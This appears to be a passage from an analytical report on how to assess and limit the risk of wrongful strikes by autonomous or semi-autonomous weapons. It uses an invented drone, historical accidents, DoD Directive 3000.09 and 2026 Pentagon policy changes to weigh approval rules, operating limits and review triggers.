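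Perrow's standard case, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag covered its indicator light. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

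Scharre applies the theory to weapons that select their own targets, using the second Patriot shootdown as an example. After the first shootdown, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April 2003, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in a mode that fired automatically once ready, and its missile hit a nearby F/A-18. Army investigators could not explain why the missile had tracked that aircraft. CNA says instead that the system had classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Analysts with the records still disagree about the sequence of events, so it is doubtful that anyone could have estimated its probability beforehand.

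The invented drone could have an accident of this kind if, for example, a lost radio link reset the aircraft's clock and made an approval that should have expired look new, just as a new supervisor took over and assumed that the vehicle had been rejected. The expiry rule, the lost-link procedure and the shift change would each have passed their own tests.

Analysts do use event trees to study combinations of events. NASA's requirements for PRA describe this as one of the method's most useful applications when events that seem minor separately can together cause severe harm. But the analyst has to know which events to chain together. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about general-purpose AI. They argue that the classical method assumes people can identify and specify the ways a system can fail, and that such AI fits this assumption poorly. The drone's software has a much narrower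 job, so the problem is smaller, but an opponent will be looking for failures that the analyst missed.

The objection is stronger for some parts of the strike than for others. Scharre compares a person who must approve each attack to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because the wait for approval stops one failure from leading to the next. The invented drone is therefore loosely coupled until approval and tightly coupled afterward, because only seconds may then remain to abort. Replacing approval with a veto would make the whole process tightly coupled.

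Engineers can partly test for unlisted failures by running complete searches with dummy weapons and recording anything that isn't in the tree. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent searches without such an event would put its rate below about 1 per cent per search. At a rate of 1 per cent, the fleet of 50 drones would still have one such event every two days.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations operate dangerous and complex systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and attribute their record to highly trained people who constantly expect failure and learn from near misses. Scharre gives the example of SUBSAFE, a programme that the US Navy set up after losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963 to check the design, materials, manufacture and testing of its submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside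 combat, about one every three years. From then until 2003, it lost only one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

This is good evidence that an organisation can reduce the rate of accidents in a complex system, even though submarines also improved in other ways over those decades. It is weaker evidence that anyone can predict the rate, because by the 3/n rule, 40 years without a loss would still be compatible with an average of one every 13 years.

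Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy the programme. He calls the American submarine service a very specific community, notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and considers it effectively impossible to hold all autonomous weapons in many countries to the same standard. Elsewhere in the paper he adds that everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. SUBSAFE can certify a hull against the pressure of the sea, but an enemy can change tactics to defeat a weapon. An armed force could still adopt the programme's practice of studying near misses. The invented drone would produce many of them, because the supervisor rejects 15.7 false alerts per search.

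### Judging by outcomes

The second reply is that people also make terrible mistakes, so the fair test is whether civilians are safer with the machine or without it. CNA argues that international talks on autonomous weapons should focus on reducing inadvertent attacks instead of on whether a person makes the final decision. It attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four people who seemed to be digging on a ridge, and what looked like a slung weapon. The four were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one person and wounded four.

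CNA also cites a 2015 analysis by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak, in which self-driving cars had five times as many crashes as conventional cars but were not at fault in any. A test of whether the cars obeyed the rules would have missed the extra crashes. Similarly, a drone team could follow every procedure and still kill more civilians than the crewed aircraft it replaced.

Judging a system by its outcomes seems the right aim, but it requires a measured record, which a new system lacks. Even 100 recorded searches are too few to reveal much about a fault that appears once in 4,000. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one a person controls, but he worries that a whole fleet could fail at once. CNA's comparison is mainly about the average and Scharre's objection is about the worst case, so the two positions are compatible, and an armed force needs to address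 both.

### What a total figure can support

People who want a system to go ahead may also give lower estimates of its risk. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another loss in the next 100 flights, and Columbia was lost during those flights.

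The total for the invented drone is most reliable for comparing designs. If the supervisor behaves as before, halving the false alarm rate halves the number of wrong attacks, whatever the supervisor's true approval rate. Many of the omissions affect both designs, so they partly cancel out.

A high total is also better evidence than a low one, because most of what the tree leaves out would add wrong attacks. The baseline of 3.9 assumes independent errors, no handoffs and no unlisted failures. If a commander considers 3.9 unacceptable under those assumptions, correcting them is unlikely to make the risk acceptable. If a supplier reported 0.001 wrong attacks per search from the same kind of tree, that would be much weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable, because one unlisted failure in every 500 searches, causing one wrong attack each time, would triple the figure.

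## Accepting, limiting and reviewing the risk

An armed force that estimates 3.9 wrong attacks per search must still decide whether to use the invented drone. Using it means accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after designers have done what they can to reduce it. Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, an authorised official must accept that risk before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, and a representative of the users must formally agree if the risk is Serious or High. The drone's risk is High, because a wrong attack can kill and nearly every search includes at least one.

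The official also needs to know what the estimate covers, so an acceptance should state the same limits as the test claims it relies on, such as the software version, road and weather. The acceptance should also expire on a set date.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense adds a policy review for autonomous weapons. Its directive on them, number 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third member is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The first review deals mostly with designs and plans, and the second with what the programme has demonstrated:

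| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Equipment, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including adversary action | Tests assess performance in those conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
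| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Unlike the senior review, the directive's testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Tests must be realistic, allow for an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, programmes must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. If the invented drone gained a mode for resuming a lost track, testers would have to examine how the drone behaves in that mode.

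The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong engagements. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and makes the standard of testing depend on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A single limit is unlikely to suit every weapon, but without one, two panels could consider the same 3.9 wrong attacks per search and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

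- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

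The first exemption covers the invented drone because its supervisor selects every target, so the programme only has to document that the drone qualifies. A similar drone whose supervisor could only veto targets would need both reviews, even if its software made far fewer mistakes. This distinction is reasonable if the supervisor's approval is a real check, but the exemption doesn't depend on how many errors the supervisor catches. If the drone had a setting for attacking without approval when the link fails, it would need the review even if crews normally left that setting off.

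In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules, so a weapon fielded urgently should still be tested. The clause sets no expiry date for waivers. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials have granted waivers.

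### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, until 3 September 2026, for an update of the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still the latest public one. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may remain secret.

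The memorandum sets two potentially conflicting aims for the update. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also ensure, including through testing, that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding because engineers can test the invented drone in snow or dust, but not in conditions that nobody has thought of.

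Suppliers have also tried to set limits on use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must now ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved changes is useful for risk assessment whatever one thinks of the dispute, because an unannounced software update would invalidate the test results.

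### The case for faster fielding

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, its leaders are to try a way of buying weapons that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027.

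A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest over the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by the autumn recess, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Bringing testers and users together could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. However, the people who want a weapon to enter service would then also oversee the tests that could delay it. Such people can be too optimistic, as NASA's managers were before the Challenger accident.

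Hegseth made the argument for speed most directly in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September. Officials who approve these weapons must treat delay as an operational risk, according to a Pentagon release carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They should reuse relevant test data and earlier approvals, and grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

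A risk assessment should include the risk of delay, because a base without a working defence may lose people while officials wait for another test. But ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a refusal must include a signed explanation and go to the counter-drone task force, and it mentions no similar duty for approvals. Officials may therefore approve doubtful cases to avoid the paperwork.

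The invented drone can show what a delay costs. Suppose that it would make one search a day for a year, and that a month of extra work would halve its false alarm rate:

| Choice | Correct attacks in the year | Wrong attacks in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Use it now and never improve it | 6,242 | 1,431 |
| Wait 30 days, then use the improved version | 5,729 | 657 |
| Use it now and switch after 30 days | 6,242 | 774 |

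Waiting looks much better than the first option, since it avoids 54 per cent of the wrong attacks and gives up 8 per cent of the correct ones. Supporters of rapid fielding would point to the third option, which keeps all the correct attacks and still gets the better software. Compared with the third option, waiting avoids about 118 wrong attacks and gives up 513 correct ones. The third option is better only if a wrong attack is less than about 4.4 times as bad as a missed target, the same ratio as before.

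However, most of what a force learns from using the system does not require live weapons. An unarmed drone over the same road would record the same alerts, and the supervisor could judge them as usual. Interim approval for unarmed searches would let engineers learn quickly without any wrong attacks, although these searches would not test the weapon's guidance or show how crews behave when an approval can kill someone.

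Engineers also need someone to monitor a system in use if they are to learn systematically from its mistakes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering 10 of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. In February, only three of the 10 authorised posts were filled in the group that helps to teach the department's AI guidelines.

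### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the White House ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with six questions about its risks. Gallego (2026) was concerned about any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in host countries, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to analyse civilian harm.

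The letter contains no evidence that anyone has compressed the tests, and the White House memorandum does not order it. Gallego also asked about two dangers that the calculation for the invented drone leaves out. An adversary might provoke a wrong attack so that an ally closes its bases or airspace to American forces. The probability of such an attack would depend on how much the adversary stood to gain, so past error rates would be a poor guide. The severity would also go beyond the deaths, because losing a base could affect every later mission.

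His question about friendly fire covers software that only recommends targets. This is a useful addition because the senior review does not cover weapons whose operators select every target, even if they rely on such recommendations. The gap matters more given the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, which foresees AI acting under human monitoring.

### Limits on where, when and how often

An armed force can reduce the risk without better recognition software by limiting how it uses the drone. The effect of each limit is easier to see if the calculation includes a term for aborted attacks:

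wrong attacks = civilian vehicles examined × false alarm rate × share of false alerts approved × share of those attacks completed

At baseline this is 980 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 1 = 3.9. In the table, an abort rule is assumed to stop 30 per cent of the wrong attacks and 5 per cent of the correct ones. These percentages and the traffic patterns are invented.

| Limit | What it changes | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks | Share that are right |
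|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3.9 | 17.1 | 81% |
| Half the road, or half the search time | Number of vehicles | 2.0 | 8.6 | 81% |
| A stretch with half the targets but a tenth of the civilian traffic | Number of vehicles and base rate | 0.4 | 8.6 | 96% |
| At most two attacks per search | Total number of attacks | 0.4 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Abort if people appear beside the vehicle | Share of attacks completed | 2.7 | 16.2 | 86% |

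Halving the area or duration of an operation halves both the harm and the military gain, so each attack is as likely to be wrong as before. A limit reduces the share of wrong attacks only if it excludes a larger proportion of civilian vehicles than of targets. A commander should therefore choose the area based on who uses the road, because a smaller area near a market could be worse than a larger one in the desert.

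Limiting the software to one type of target keeps the false alarm rate down. If it also looked for a second type, with the same false alarm rate and independent errors, it would flag 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent, of the civilian vehicles. Wrong attacks would rise to 7.8 per search, though the drone would also find more targets.

Weather limits can be especially effective. In the earlier example with dust, a search caused 8.3 wrong attacks, 7.0 of them in dust. A ban on attacks in dust would leave 1.3 wrong attacks and prevent about a tenth of the correct ones, if dust hides the same share of targets as of other vehicles. If the drone were also limited to the quieter stretch of road, it would make 7.7 correct attacks and 0.13 wrong ones, or 58 correct for each wrong one. That is much better than 4.4, but still too few for a commander who considers a wrong attack 99 times as bad as a missed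 target.

A cap on the number of attacks leaves the share unchanged but limits the damage from errors that nobody predicted. In the earlier fleet of 50 drones, a shared software fault caused 294 extra wrong attacks a day. If each drone carried only two weapons and made one search a day, the fleet could make no more than 100 attacks a day, right or wrong. This limit is also hard to defeat, because a software fault can't make a drone fire more weapons than it carries. A limit on area depends on measuring the drone's position, which jamming can prevent.

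### What should trigger a new assessment

An approval under the Department of Defense directive no longer covers an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Similarly, the counter-drone memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Both rules avoid needless repetition, but they require someone to judge whether a change is substantial before running the tests that would show it. For learned software, it is safer to rerun the earlier tests, including the hidden ones, after every update.

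New terrain can raise the risk even if the software performs as before. If the hypothetical drone moved to a road where only 5 vehicles in 1,000 were targets, it would make about 4.3 correct attacks and 4.0 wrong ones per search, and the share of attacks that are correct would fall from 81 to 52 per cent.

Engineers can set numerical triggers in advance so that they don't have to argue about each unusual result. The invented software should raise an average of 19.6 false alerts per search. If its errors are independent, chance alone would produce more than 33 in fewer than one search in 500. If the false alarm rate had risen to 5 per cent, about 99 searches in 100 would exceed 33. One such search is therefore good reason to suspend attacks and look for a cause, provided that somebody checks the recordings to see which alerts were false. The cause could also be a cluster of similar vehicles,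 which would be useful to know about too.

False alerts that the supervisor rejects count as near misses. They are too common to justify stopping every time, but their pattern can reveal a problem. If one make of lorry suddenly accounts for most of them, a mistaken attack on a lorry of that make may follow.

How much a wrong engagement should change the estimate depends on what the engineers had claimed. If they had predicted 3.9 per search, another is tragic but unsurprising, and the people who accepted the risk have to ask why they did. If they had claimed one in 1,000 searches and one happened within the first ten, that had only about a 1 per cent chance of happening under their claim. In either case, attacks should stop until investigators know the cause. After the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, crews kept their batteries on standby instead, and the second shootdown came ten days later.

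### Open challenge and voting rules

Lawless wants people to challenge risk findings openly. His main evidence is that nuclear clean-up went faster under majority rule at Savannah River than under consensus rule at Hanford.

Majority rule should be faster because a few objectors cannot block a proposal. If each of 25 board members independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting (invented figures), all of them would agree only 28 per cent of the time, while a majority would almost always be in favour. The speed of the Savannah River board therefore does not show that it judged risks better. Majority rule may still have been better for the purpose, because the waste stays dangerous during any delay.

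For a strike, the same comparison points towards consensus. Suppose that three people must judge each of the invented drone's alerts, and that each rejects 80 per cent of false alerts and 5 per cent of true ones, independently of the others:

| Rule for approval | Wrong attacks per search | Correct attacks per search |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor decides | 3.9 | 17.1 |
| Two of three must approve | 2.0 | 17.9 |
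| All three must approve | 0.16 | 15.4 |

Majority rule finds slightly more targets than unanimity, but it also causes 13 times as many wrong attacks. The real difference will be smaller if all three look at the same picture, because their errors will overlap. The difference is still a reason to let one person with a serious doubt hold up an attack, although the same rule would work poorly in a waste clean-up.

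The public cannot debate most individual strikes, because the evidence is secret, the target may leave within minutes, and the people in the vehicle cannot argue their own case. In Kabul, outsiders could retrace the driver's day only after the missile had killed him. But these obstacles hardly apply to the assessment of the weapon, which takes months. Officials could publish the error rates, the test conditions and the reasons for accepting the risk, while leaving out details that would help an enemy deceive the software. Where even the rates must stay secret, auditors and members of Congress with security clearances could challenge them. Lawless's argument therefore applies well to approving a weapon but only partly to using it.

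A challenge team, which suits the problem Said found in Kabul, is the closest substitute for open debate during a strike. The evidence for such teams in drone operations is mostly anecdotal. At Nogales, the instructor who walked in saw the misplaced controls, and on another flight a relief crew caught a dangerous lost-link plan. Both cases suggest that newcomers help catch errors, but such stories favour successes because nobody records the times a newcomer noticed nothing. Separate reviewers can also lack authority, as in the Uruzgan strike, where the video screeners could only advise.

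An armed force could measure the benefit of a challenge team in exercises with dummy weapons. It would assign a team to half of the searches at random and compare the share of false alerts that supervisors approve with and without one. To reliably detect a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, it would need about 200 false alerts in each group. That would take about 20 searches of the invented road in total, or more if the same few supervisors took part in all of them.
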